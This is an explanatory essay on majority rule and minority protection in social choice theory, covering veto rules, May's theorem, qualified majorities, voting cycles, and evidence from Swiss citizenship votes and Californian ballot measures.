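# Majority Rule, Minority Protection and Veto-Based Voting

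## What is the conflict between majority rule and minority protection?

A group that must settle on one outcome for all its members can pursue two different aims. It can look for the option that is as good as possible for as many members as possible (the majority principle), or it can steer clear of options that are very bad for some individual or group (minority protection). Social choice theory, the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, keeps these aims apart because they often lead to different options. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give an example with 100 people and three options, *a*, *b* and *c*:

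- 60 people prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*.
- 40 people prefer *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

All 100 people prefer *b* to *c*, so nobody has a reason to choose *c*. The choice between *a* and *b* is harder. Sixty people like *a* best, but it is the worst outcome for the other 40. Those 40 like *b* best, and nobody ranks it last.

Ianovski and Kondratev think the answer depends on what the group is choosing. If the options are presidential candidates, *a* has the better claim, because 60% of the public would keep challenging whatever *b* tried to do. If they are candidates for prime minister in a parliamentary system, *b* would achieve very little in office. If they are meeting times, *b* looks better, because most people could presumably come at time *b*, while the hall would be half empty at time *a*. If they are government budgets, *a* neglects the interests of nearly half the population.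 If they are terms for settling an armed conflict, *a* would probably not stop the fighting, since 40% of the people would get the terms they like least.

The rankings are the same in all four cases, so the cases must differ in something the rankings leave out. One difference is whose cooperation is needed afterwards. Another is strength of feeling. Suppose the 60 people would score *a* at 10 out of 10 and *b* at 9, while the 40 would score *b* at 10 and *a* at 0. Then *b* has 940 points in total and *a* has 600. Now suppose the 60 would give *b* only 1 point, while the 40 would give *b* 10, *c* 9 and *a* a tolerable 8. Then *a* leads by 920 to 460. Both sets of scores produce the rankings above.

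### Voters, profiles and tests

The members of the group are *voters*, and an *option* is anything they could choose, such as a candidate, a policy, a date or a text. A voter's *ranking* lists the options from best to worst, and a *profile* is all the voters' rankings together. A *coalition* is any set of voters, so the 40 people above form a coalition even if they have never met. A *voting rule* selects a winning option, or several tied ones, for each profile. By convention, *n* is the number of voters and *m* is the number of options, so here *n* is 100 and *m* is 3.

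Two fairness conditions for voting rules are anonymity and neutrality. A rule is *anonymous* if it treats all voters alike, so that the result depends only on how many voters have each ranking. A constitution that lets one named community block a decision is not anonymous. A rule is *neutral* if it treats all options alike, so that if every voter swaps *a* and *b* on the ballot, the result swaps them too. A rule that keeps the existing law unless two thirds vote against it is not neutral. Any rule that meets both conditions must sometimes produce a tie. For example, if one voter prefers *a* to *b* and the only other voter prefers *b* to *a*, the rule cannot name a single winner.

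*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2018) collects the standard tests of whether a rule respects a majority. Under the *majority criterion*, an option that more than half the voters rank first must win, which in the example is *a*. Under the *majority loser criterion*, an option that more than half the voters rank last must not win. This rules out *c*, the last choice of 60 people, but not *a*, the last choice of only 40. The criterion protects voters from their last choice only when they are a majority.

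A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist, is an option that beats every other in one-to-one majority contests. Here *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 60 to 40. An option that more than half of voters rank first is always a Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner doesn't need such a majority, and some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Finally, one option *Pareto-dominates* another if every voter prefers it, as every voter here prefers *b* to *c*. This test favors neither the majority nor the minority, because no voter prefers the dominated option to the one that dominates it.

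### What the common rules choose

Four rules cover most of the ground, and on this profile they split evenly.

| Rule | How it works | Count in the example | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first places wins | *a* 60, *b* 40, *c* 0 | *a* |
| Instant-runoff | If no option has more than half the first places, the one with the fewest drops out and its ballots pass to the next option on them; repeat | *a* has 60 at the first count | *a* |
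| Borda | An option earns *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, down to 0 for each last place | *b* 140, *a* 120, *c* 40 | *b* |
| One-vote veto | Each voter votes against one option, the last on the ballot; the fewest votes against wins | *b* 0, *a* 40, *c* 60 | *b* |

Borda and the one-vote veto rule choose *b* for different reasons. Under Borda, *b* wins because it collects points from the 60 voters who rank it second. If seven voters move to that camp, making it 67, *a* wins by 134 points to 133. Under the one-vote veto rule, enlarging the camp doesn't help *a* unless it includes everyone. If 99 people ranked *a* first and one ranked it last, *b* would still win, because it would have no votes against it and *a* would have one.

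The one-vote veto rule is also crude because it can tie two alternatives even when one Pareto-dominates the other. If all 100 voters ranked *a* first, *b* second and *c* last, neither *a* nor *b* would have a vote against it, so the two would tie.

If *c* is removed, all four rules choose *a* by 60 to 40, because each option's last places are then the other's first places. So *b* wins under Borda and the one-vote veto rule only because *c* is on the list, even though nobody would choose *c*. The protection these rules give the 40 people depends on the list of options as well as on the votes, and whoever draws up the list has some control over that protection.

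It would be a mistake to read plurality as simply the majority's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four options, which are here *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*:

- 3 voters rank them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*.
- 5 voters rank them *w*, *y*, *x*, *z*.
- 7 voters rank them *x*, *z*, *y*, *w*.
- 6 voters rank them *y*, *x*, *z*, *w*.

Plurality elects *w*, which has 8 first places, although 13 of the 21 voters rank it last. Borda elects *x*, with 44 points to 38 for *y*. The Condorcet winner is *y*, which beats *w* by 13 to 8, *x* by 11 to 10 and *z* by 14 to 7. Instant-runoff eliminates *z* and then *y*, whose six ballots pass to *x*, and *x* beats *w* by 13 to 8. The one-vote veto rule produces a tie between *x* and *y*, since neither has any votes against it. Plurality always elects a candidate that a majority ranks first, but when a majority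 agrees only on which candidate it likes least, plurality can elect that candidate.

This weakness is hard to repair within the same family of rules. Plurality, Borda and the one-vote veto rule are all *scoring rules*, which award a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. Kondratev and Nesterov cite proofs, by Sanver and by Woeginger, that with three or more options no scoring rule can meet both the majority criterion and the majority loser criterion. Any scoring rule that rewards second place more than last place will, for some set of ballots, let a broadly liked second choice overtake a majority's favourite, as *b* does under Borda. Only plurality avoids this, and plurality can elect an option that most voters rank last. Instant-runoff is not a scoring rule and meets both criteria, but those criteria protect majorities, and the rule does not help the 40 people in the first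 example.

### What a single vote can guarantee

The conflict takes its simplest form when each voter may name only one option. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) point out in *k-ApprovalVeto* that only two rules are then natural. Under plurality, voters name the option they like best, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the one-vote veto rule, they name the option they like least, and the option with the fewest votes wins.

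Plurality guarantees that an option with more than half the first places wins, because the other options together have less than half. The one-vote veto rule has a weaker guarantee, which Kizilkaya and Kempe call the *minority criterion*: with *n* voters and *m* options, an option that more than *n*/*m* voters rank last cannot win. Each voter ranks exactly one option last, so the options average *n*/*m* last places each. The winner has the fewest last places, so it cannot have more than the average.

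With 100 voters and three options, *n*/*m* is 33⅓. The 40 people who rank *a* last are more than that, so *a* cannot win. With ten options, 11 of the 100 voters would be enough to block an option. With more options than voters, *n*/*m* is less than one, so even a single voter is guaranteed to avoid their last choice. With two options, *n*/*m* is 50, so only a majority is guaranteed to block an option.

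No rule can guarantee more than this, however detailed its ballots are. Suppose there are 99 voters and three options, and each option is ranked last by 33 voters. Whichever option wins is then ranked last by exactly *n*/*m* = 33 voters, and a rule that excluded every option with 33 last places would have none left. The same construction works for any number of options, with *m* equal groups of voters that each rank a different option last.

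The guarantee has a gap, though, because it concerns only the last place on each ballot. Suppose 100 voters rank five options, *a* to *e*. A coalition of 45 voters puts *d* and *e* in the bottom two places, 44 of them with *d* last and one with *e* last. The other 55 voters split their last places almost evenly among *a*, *b* and *c*. Option *e* then wins with a single vote against it, although 45 people rank it fourth or last. The coalition could have defeated both *d* and *e* by coordinating so that about half its members put *e* last. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, removes the need for such coordination by letting every coalition exclude a share of the options that matches its share of the voters.

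The 60/40 example proves that no voting rule can always satisfy both the majority and minority criteria. The majority criterion requires that *a* win, since 60 voters rank it first. The minority criterion requires that *a* lose, since 40 voters rank it last and 40 is more than 33⅓. With three options, the criteria can conflict whenever the majority is larger than half and smaller than two thirds of the voters. More options widen this range, and with ten options its upper limit is nine tenths. With only two options, the criteria never conflict.

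### How exact the two principles are

Kizilkaya and Kempe observe that constitutional democracies try to honour both majority rule and minority protection, citing two American presidents. Thomas Jefferson said in his first inaugural address that the majority's will should prevail but had to be reasonable to be rightful. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 51 that a majority with a common interest would leave the minority's rights insecure. Such general statements are easy to agree with, partly because they leave so much open.

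The majority principle can be made precise in several ways, and these can disagree. In the 21-voter example, no option has a majority of first places, and the Condorcet winner, *y*, does not have the highest Borda score. Minority protection requires even more to be specified, including how large a group must be to deserve protection and how bad an outcome must be before the group may refuse it. The one-vote veto rule lets a group of more than *n*/*m* voters refuse their worst option, but other choices are possible for both the group's size and what it may refuse.

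*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes majority rule from minority protection in asking which options a society should consider acceptable before anyone makes the final choice. In its model, voters report how much they value each option and which options they accept. One reason to exclude an option is *insufficient support*, meaning that too few voters accept it. The threshold might be 40% in one setting and 90% in another, and each option passes or fails by its own count. Another reason is that the option comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.

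Dong and colleagues argue that a count of acceptances cannot settle that second matter. Forty rejections out of 100 may come from scattered voters who mildly dislike the option and agree on nothing else, or from a cohesive group that ranks it near the bottom of every ballot. In their view, only the cohesive group should be able to exclude the option however much the rest of the electorate wants it. This seems right, but an anonymous rule considers only how many people object and where they rank the option, not who they are or why they object. Forty voters who would lose their homes have the same power to block an option as forty who would lose a tax exemption, if both groups submit the same rankings.

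## Why should the majority decide, and when does that argument fail?

Under simple majority rule, a group votes on two options and the one with more votes wins. Parliaments, committees and referendums use it widely. There are at least four good arguments for it, and they make different assumptions. When a minority objects to majority rule, it usually claims that one of these assumptions is false.

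### May's theorem

The best-known argument is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). Each voter prefers option *x*, prefers option *y* or is indifferent, and the result is a win for *x*, a win for *y* or a tie. May set four conditions for the rule that turns votes into a result:

- It is decisive: it gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes.
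- It is anonymous: it treats all voters alike.
- It is neutral: it treats both options alike.
- It is positively responsive: if *x* is tied or winning and one voter moves towards *x*, then *x* wins.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) goes through the proof. Suppose *x* and *y* have equal support and the rule picks *x*. If every voter switches sides, neutrality requires that *y* now win. But each option still has as many supporters as before, and an anonymous rule depends only on those numbers, so *x* must still win. This is a contradiction, so equal support must give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for *x* then breaks the tie in its favour, and further votes keep it ahead. The same holds for *y*.

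Hansen also lists rules that break just one condition. For example, counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness, because one voter's change of mind usually has no effect.

The theorem implies that a sensible rule that lets 40 voters defeat 60 must favour either some voters, as a veto for a named community does, or one of the options, as a two-thirds requirement does. Suppose instead that the rule is anonymous and neutral, so it treats all voters alike and both options alike. The 40 then win whichever option they support, so *x* wins with 40 votes and loses with 60. This means an option can lose by gaining supporters, which no sensible rule allows.

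May's argument for majority rule depends on there being exactly two options. May thought that larger choices could be reduced to pairs, but Kenneth Arrow objected, as Hansen recounts, that choices between pairs need not settle a choice among three. A majority may prefer *x* to *y*, another *y* to *z*, and a third *z* to *x*. Arrow also pointed out that with more than two options, plurality and Borda both meet May's conditions, yet they often elect different winners. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) recovers part of the theorem by adding a condition, roughly that a winner must still win after losing options are removed. The only rule that then qualifies is the one that picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, and such an option does not always exist.

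Defenders of majority rule can reply that a group can always break a complicated issue into a series of two-way votes. In *Majority rule*, the political theorist Eddie Hyland describes a community that needs a new power station and votes first on nuclear or non-nuclear, then on the remaining technologies, then on size and location. This always produces a decision, but in a cycle like the one above, the option that enters the voting last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome.

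### The chance of being on the losing side

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule people would choose for a committee if they did not yet know what proposals would come up or what they would think of them. He assumed that they would want to minimize how often a proposal they supported failed or one they opposed passed. He concluded that they would choose majority rule, and Michael Taylor published a general proof the same year.

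Take a committee of five in which each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others.

| Votes needed to pass | Chance that a given member loses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 (majority) | 31.3% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 46.9% |

Majority rule puts the smaller group on the losing side of every vote, so it always produces the fewest possible losers. If all members are equally likely to be among the losers, this also gives each member the lowest risk of losing.

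That "if" matters, and so does the decision to count losses without considering their size. Hyland presents a similar argument that over a long series of votes, everyone can expect to win more often than they lose. But Hyland estimates that results come close to their probabilities only after more than a thousand cases, and few groups vote on that many important issues.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem assumes that one of two options is correct and that each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of picking it. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

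With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The votes have to be independent. Suppose the 101 voters belong to three camps of nearly equal size, and everyone in each camp copies that camp's newspaper. Each newspaper is independently right 60% of the time. Any two camps make a majority, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time, the same as with three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. A prejudice that most voters share also makes the majority less reliable, because those voters make the same mistake.

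Where the theorem applies, the result is evidence that the minority was wrong, which gives them an unusually good reason to accept defeat. The theorem doesn't apply to conflicts of interest. For example, 40 people who vote against a new runway because they would lose their homes are not mistaken, even if they are outvoted.

### Equal respect

The remaining argument is that majority rule treats people as equals, and Hyland gives two versions of it. The first is about outcomes. Everyone's interests matter equally, and ideally everyone would be satisfied, but if that is impossible, satisfying more people comes closer to the ideal than satisfying fewer. The second is about power. If everyone is entitled to an equal share of power, all votes must have equal weight, and a minority can prevail only if its members' votes weigh more.

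Equal treatment alone does not justify choosing majority rule over other procedures. The political theorist Jack Lively, whose 1975 book *Democracy* Hyland discusses, pointed out that a fair lottery, in which one randomly drawn voter decides, also gives everyone the same opportunity beforehand. Lively called this *prospective* equality. *Retrospective* equality holds if everyone's vote turns out to have contributed equally to the decision. The lottery falls far short of this because only one vote affects the outcome. Majority rule does better, but the losers' votes still contribute nothing to the outcome. People can reasonably accept that if the losers change from one vote to the next.

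### When the losers have more at stake

Suppose a town of 100 people votes on a proposal under which 60 people would gain 1 unit each and the other 40 would lose 3 units each. It passes 60 to 40. The gains total 60 units and the losses 120, so the town as a whole is 60 units worse off.

Rae's argument fails here even for people who don't know which side they will be on. They have a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 3, so on average they lose 0.6. Majority rule still gives them the lowest chance of losing, but they would be better off if the proposal failed. The smaller the majority, the less each loser has to lose, relative to each winner's gain, for a proposal to do net harm. With a 60/40 split, each loser must lose more than 1.5 times what each winner gains. With a 51/49 split, losses 5% larger than the gains are enough, while with a 90/10 split they must be more than nine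 times as large.

May's theorem cannot help, because votes, like rankings, contain no information about the size of gains and losses.

The political scientist Robert Dahl made this problem famous in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He described a model, "populist democracy", in which the most preferred option is by definition the one that most people prefer, and asked whether this still made sense if the minority cared much more than the majority. In Hyland's version, 51% prefer *A* but regard *B* as nearly as good, while the other 49% see *B* as vital and *A* as a disaster. Hyland thinks there is a very plausible case that *B* is really the more preferred option, though he concedes that "more preferred" may have no exact meaning.

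Hyland also considers two objections to taking intensity into account. One is that people may feel strongly because they have not thought much, so a rule that rewards intensity would reward bigotry. This is a good objection to counting feelings but a weaker one to counting stakes, since losing a home is a large loss however calmly the owner takes it. The more serious objection is that a vote does not show how much voters care, and it is hard to imagine an institution that could measure this reliably. Some voting rules ask voters how strongly they feel, but this may give them a reason to exaggerate.

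### When the same people always lose

Even when everyone has an equal stake, the same people can lose every vote. Hyland imagines a community of Reds and Blues in which all Reds agree with one another on every issue and all Blues disagree with them. If there are 60 Reds and 40 Blues, the Reds win every vote.

Majority rule has still produced the fewest possible losers in each vote. The average person has lost four votes out of ten, just as if 40 random people had lost each time. But if the losers were random, a given person would lose all ten votes in only about one in 10,000 series of ten votes. Blues who know they are Blues therefore have no reason to accept majority rule on the ground that it minimises their chance of losing.

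Early defeats can also cause later ones. In Hyland's extreme case, a vote takes away a group's right to vote, so the group can't win any later vote. Hyland's real example of a persisting minority is the Catholic nationalists of Northern Ireland, whose position some theorists regard as equivalent to having no vote at all. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought this misunderstood power, which he took to be the potential to affect outcomes. On his view, each member of the minority has as much power as each member of the majority, and the majority wins because more people want the same outcome. Barry may be right about the word, but the argument for majority rule based on people's chances of winning still fails when the same group keeps losing.

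In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), James Madison defined a faction as a group whose shared passion or interest runs against other citizens' rights or the good of the community. A minority faction is a limited threat because the majority can outvote it, but voting offers no remedy when the faction is itself the majority. Madison complained that governments too often settled matters by "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority".

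Madison's remedies were elected representatives, who might be wiser than the public, and a large republic. The more interests a country contains, the less likely a majority is to share a motive to oppress anyone, or to be able to act together if it does. *Federalist* No. 51 rejects the alternative of an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler, because that authority might side with the oppressors. So Madison's protection for the Blues is a society with many colours and no permanent Red majority. This protection relies on a prediction about how people will divide, which fails where one division dominates all the others.

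### Swiss votes on citizenship

Switzerland provides unusually good evidence of what majorities do when they vote directly on members of a minority. Immigrants there apply to their municipality for citizenship. In the early 1990s, citizens voted on each application in about 79% of municipalities, usually by a show of hands at an assembly and in a few places by secret ballot. In most of the remaining municipalities, the elected council decided.

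Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, studied the secret ballots on citizenship applications, for which voters received a written description of each applicant. Country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic. Applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than otherwise similar applicants from northern or western Europe, while language skills and integration, which the law does allow voters to consider, made almost no difference. In terms of the jury theorem, the voters were answering a partly factual question, and a shared prejudice led many of them to the same wrong answer.

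This does not yet show that elected councils would have done better. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner 2019) tests this with data from about 1,400 municipalities for 1991 to 2009. In 2003 the Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional, because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and therefore to know the reasons. Further rulings and cantonal laws followed, and about 600 municipalities had to hand the decision to their councils. Because they did not choose to switch, it is much easier to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of local attitudes.

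Under direct votes, municipalities naturalised an average of 2% of eligible foreigners a year. The switch to councils raised the rate by 1.22 percentage points, an increase of about 60% (with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 79%). Within three years the estimated increase had grown to more than 100%. Several checks support the result:

- In the five years before the switch, the municipalities that later changed showed no unusual trend.
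- Applications took three to five years to process, so better-qualified people could not have applied in anticipation of the change.
- The rate of a separate kind of naturalisation, for people married to Swiss citizens, did not change. Federal officials decide those cases.

Councils also decide by majority vote, but their majorities behaved differently. Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that this is because councillors must give reasons for a rejection, which a court may review, while a citizen in an assembly needs no reason. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most from the switch to councils. The effect was large where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong and close to zero where it was weak. Councils approved more people in the year after applicants won appeals, but citizens' assemblies did not.

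A rival explanation is that councillors liked immigrants more than voters did. Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that this would have produced similar gains everywhere and for every group. Their argument is persuasive, although they had no direct data on councillors' opinions.

The study is therefore evidence against majority votes without reasons or review, and much weaker evidence against majority rule in general. The applicants were not citizens and had no vote on their own applications, so they were also not outvoted voters of the kind Rae and Hyland discuss. Hainmueller and Hangartner warn against concluding that direct democracy generally harms minorities.

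### Ballot measures in the United States

American evidence is more mixed. *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote* (Gamble 1997) examined more than three decades of ballot measures on subjects such as school desegregation, housing, gay rights and official English. Voters approved over three quarters of the citizens' initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

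Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, objected that such measures are rare, counting only eight among the 128 initiatives and referendums in California since 1970. They then used exit polls on 51 Californian propositions between 1978 and 2000, with about 195,000 reported votes, to measure how often each group was on the winning side. Across all propositions, white voters won 61% of the time, and black, Latino and Asian American voters 56%. After adjusting for income, education, party and other characteristics, the gap shrank to two or three points.

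The results were different for the six propositions in the data that directly targeted minorities, on subjects such as bilingual education and services for illegal immigrants. The adjusted chance of being on the winning side was 71% for white voters, 64% for black voters, 56% for Asian Americans and 40% for Latinos. Proposition 209, which ended affirmative action in the state's public sector, passed although 74% of black voters and 76% of Latino voters opposed it.

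Hajnal and colleagues conclude that critics have overstated the harm, which is fair as a description of how often people win. But counting wins treats every proposition as equally important, an assumption Dahl questioned. A Latino voter who was on the winning side of five bond measures and lost on Proposition 187, which denied most public services to illegal immigrants, won five votes out of six, but those five wins may not have made up for the one loss.

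Their explanation of why minorities usually did well in California is close to Madison's. White voters made up 68% of the electorate and could have won every time by voting together, but on the average proposition only 61% of them voted the same way. If the other 32% had been united, they would have needed only 19 of every 68 white voters to form a majority. The minority groups were divided too, and people of all groups agreed on most issues.

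Later work found somewhat more harm. *Who loses in direct democracy?* (Moore and Ravishankar, 2012) also studied California and found that minority voters were two to five percentage points less likely to win than similar white voters, even when racially targeted propositions were excluded. *Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2011) compared anti-minority proposals in all 50 states from 1995 to 2004, both ordinary bills and ballot measures, and found that states with direct democracy were more likely to pass them. But these states may differ from the others in many ways, so this comparison is less convincing than the Swiss one.

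A ballot campaign may also do harm whether or not the measure passes. In *Campaigns for ballot initiatives on minority rights may increase animosity*, Donovan uses surveys from before and after the 2004 campaigns for bans on same-sex marriage to argue that promoting such measures can stigmatise the group they target.

### How defenders of majority rule reply

One reply is that critics compare majority votes with an ideal instead of with the real alternatives. The economist John Matsusaka (2025), who runs an institute devoted to direct democracy, calls the evidence that direct democracy produces more anti-minority laws "limited and mixed" and notes that a tyrannical majority can also act through its representatives. In earlier work, he pointed out that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South. This is a strong argument against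 replacing referendums with parliamentary votes, but it doesn't address how to protect a minority that loses in both.

Matsusaka also relies on other safeguards. Courts can review ballot measures as well as statutes, and voters pass laws without administering them. Both safeguards were weak or missing in the Swiss citizenship votes, where citizens applied the law to named individuals and gave no reasons for a court to examine. This suggests that majority rule is safer for making general laws than for judging particular people. But courts can protect only interests that the law recognises as rights, and a group can lose every vote on roads, schools and taxes without its rights being violated.

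Minority voters in California have supported majority lawmaking by initiative about as much as white voters have. PPIC's *Nonwhite Voters Generally On Winning Side In State Initiative Elections* (2001) cites a survey in which 69% of Latinos, 72% of African Americans and 67% of Asian Americans in the state said it was a good thing that a majority of voters could make laws through initiatives, compared with 68% of whites. Some theorists argue that majority rule protects minorities better than stricter rules do, because today's losers need fewer allies to reverse a decision.

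Lively replies that when people want incompatible things, some of them must lose, and no voting rule can guarantee that every vote contributes equally to the result. Even a unanimity requirement, which makes a decision depend on every voter's consent, can't guarantee this. If 99 people want a change and one refuses, that one person decides the outcome for all 100.

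## Do qualified majorities protect minorities?

A group that finds unanimity too demanding can still require more than a bare majority. Under a *qualified majority* rule, also called a supermajority rule, a proposal passes only if at least a share *q* of the voters, called the *quota*, supports it. Otherwise the *status quo*, the existing law or arrangement, continues. The US Congress, for example, needs two thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto, and the Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills.

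### How a quota creates a blocking minority

If a proposal needs a share *q* of the votes, opponents can stop it with any share over 1 − *q*. A group just large enough to do this is a *blocking minority*. The table gives the numbers for 100 voters. Its last column assumes that all winners gain the same amount, all losers lose the same amount and everyone votes according to their own gain or loss.

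| Quota | Votes to pass | Votes to block | A proposal that passes can do net harm only if each loser loses more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 1.04 times each winner's gain |
| 55% | 55 | 46 | 1.2 times |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 | 2 times |
| 90% | 90 | 11 | 9 times |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | (nobody loses) |

In the town where 60 people would gain 1 unit each and 40 would lose 3, the proposal passes with a 55% quota and fails with a two-thirds quota, which is the better result. If the 60 would instead gain 3 units each and the 40 would lose only 1, the total gain would be 180 units and the total loss 40, but the two-thirds quota would still stop the proposal. The result is the same because a quota, like simple majority rule, depends only on how many people vote each way, not on how much each person gains or loses.

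A qualified majority protects only minorities above a certain size. Among 100 voters, a two-thirds quota lets a minority block a proposal only if at least 34 vote together. Protecting a group of 11 takes a 90% quota, which lets any other group of 11 block proposals too, including one that wants to keep a privilege at everyone else's expense.

### Buchanan and Tullock's best quota

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which quota a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. They thought the person would weigh two costs:

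- *External costs* are what the person expects to lose from decisions that others make against their interests. These fall as the quota rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because the person can then refuse any harmful proposal.
- *Decision costs* are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. These rise with the quota, and rise steeply near unanimity, where every voter becomes indispensable and can hold out for a better deal.

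The best quota has the lowest sum of external costs and decision costs. Suppose that at a quota of *q*, external costs are 100 × (1 − *q*) and decision costs are 4 ÷ (1 − *q*), in the same unit. The total is 58 at a 50% quota, about 45 at two thirds, and 50 at 90%. It is lowest at 80%, where it is 40. If the group's decisions could do only a quarter as much harm, external costs would be 25 × (1 − *q*) and the best quota would drop to 60%.

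Buchanan and Tullock argued that simple majority has no special status. They wanted high quotas for decisions that could alter people's basic rights or property, and lower ones for routine business.

They also argued that unanimity is less paralysing than it looks, because winners can compensate losers. In the example with a total gain of 180 and a total loss of 40, each of the 60 winners could pay 1 unit, giving each of the 40 losers 1.5 units. Everyone would then be better off and have a reason to vote yes. In the example with a gain of 60 and a loss of 120, the winners gain too little to compensate the losers, so the proposal fails. If bargaining cost nothing, unanimity would pass every proposal that does more good than harm and no others.

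But bargaining also lets voters use a veto to extract concessions, which Brian Barry called an *offensive veto*. The good proposal creates a surplus of 140 units, and under unanimity any single voter can threaten to veto it unless they get most of that surplus.

Douglas Rae objected that Buchanan and Tullock's external costs include the harm from an unwanted decision but leave out the harm from failing to get a decision one needs. If the two harms are equally large and equally likely, Rae's calculation favours simple majority rule. The case for a high quota therefore depends on the belief that making a bad change is worse than missing a good one.

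### Quotas that rule out voting cycles

Another argument for a high quota is that it makes decisions last. Majority preferences can form a cycle, as in Arrow's objection to May. If three equal groups rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x*; and *z*, *x*, *y*, then two thirds of the voters prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*. Whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another, so a majority can always overturn a decision that protects a minority.

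In 1979, the economist Joseph Greenberg showed that no such cycle can arise among *m* options if the quota is above (*m* − 1)/*m*. That means a quota of more than two thirds for three options, three quarters for four and 90% for ten.

With three options, suppose more than two thirds of the voters support each step of the cycle. Then fewer than one third oppose each step, so the opponents of the three steps, taken together, cannot include every voter. At least one voter must therefore support every step, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, which no ranking allows.

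This guarantee requires near-unanimity when there are thousands of options, such as the possible versions of a budget. Greenberg also covered options that vary along several dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of military spending. With *d* dimensions, the quota must exceed *d*/(*d* + 1), which also approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows.

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found a much lower figure in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) by assuming that each voter has an ideal policy and prefers options closer to it. They also assumed that opinion has a single broad peak, meaning that the number of voters at a position halfway between two others is at least the average of the numbers at those two. Under these conditions, no other policy can win 64% of the vote against the average of the voters' ideal policies.

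The two-dimensional case helps show why. Suppose the voters' ideal policies are spread evenly over a triangle. When the group compares the average position with a challenger, a straight line separates the two sets of supporters, and the average position lies on its own supporters' side. Any line through the average position leaves at least four ninths of the triangle's area on each side, so the challenger can win at most five ninths of the votes, or 55.6%. In *d* dimensions, the challenger's maximum share is 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*. This is 50% for one dimension and 57.8% for three, and it never exceeds 63.2%.

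The single-peak condition excludes societies divided into separate camps, which are also the ones where minorities have most to fear. If three equal camps sit at the corners of the triangle, two of them can always agree on a policy closer to both than the current one, so two thirds of the voters can replace any policy, even under a 64% quota.

### Who benefits from the status quo

A qualified majority makes existing decisions harder to change, whether they are good or bad, so the protection it gives a minority depends on which option is already in force. In the 100-person example at the start, *a* is the favourite of 60 people and the last choice of the other 40. With a two-thirds quota, the 40 can keep *a* out if *b* is already in force, but they cannot get rid of *a* once it is in force.

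A qualified majority rule can leave a minority worse off than simple majority rule would. Suppose a town's schools teach only in the language of 70 of its 100 residents. The other 30 want lessons in their own language as well, and 25 of the 70 agree. Under simple majority rule, the change passes by 55 to 45. Under a two-thirds quota it fails, and the 45 voters who block it all belong to the majority language group.

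Rae pointed out in 1975 that keeping things as they are is also a decision, so when people disagree, any outcome is one that somebody has not consented to. A unanimity rule ensures general consent only if everyone accepted the status quo to begin with. James Madison had a similar worry about requiring more than a majority in Congress. When justice called for a new law, he wrote in *Federalist* No. 58, "the power would be transferred to the minority", which might also use its position to extort favours. In the twentieth century, southern senators used the Senate's supermajority requirement for ending debate to obstruct civil rights bills, which helped to maintain the oppression of black Americans.

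The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any higher quota. One of his examples has eight voters at the corners of a triangle, three at *A*, three at *B* and two at *C*. Each voter wants a policy as close as possible to their own corner.

- With five votes to pass, any two corners can form a majority. The two voters at *C* are as useful as partners as anyone else, so they have equal bargaining power.
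- With six votes to pass, *A* and *B* together have exactly enough, and neither can replace the other with *C*. The voters at *C* lose all their influence.
- With seven votes to pass, a change needs support from all three corners. *C* gains a veto, but so do *A* and *B*, and any policy inside the triangle is now permanent, including one right next to *A*.

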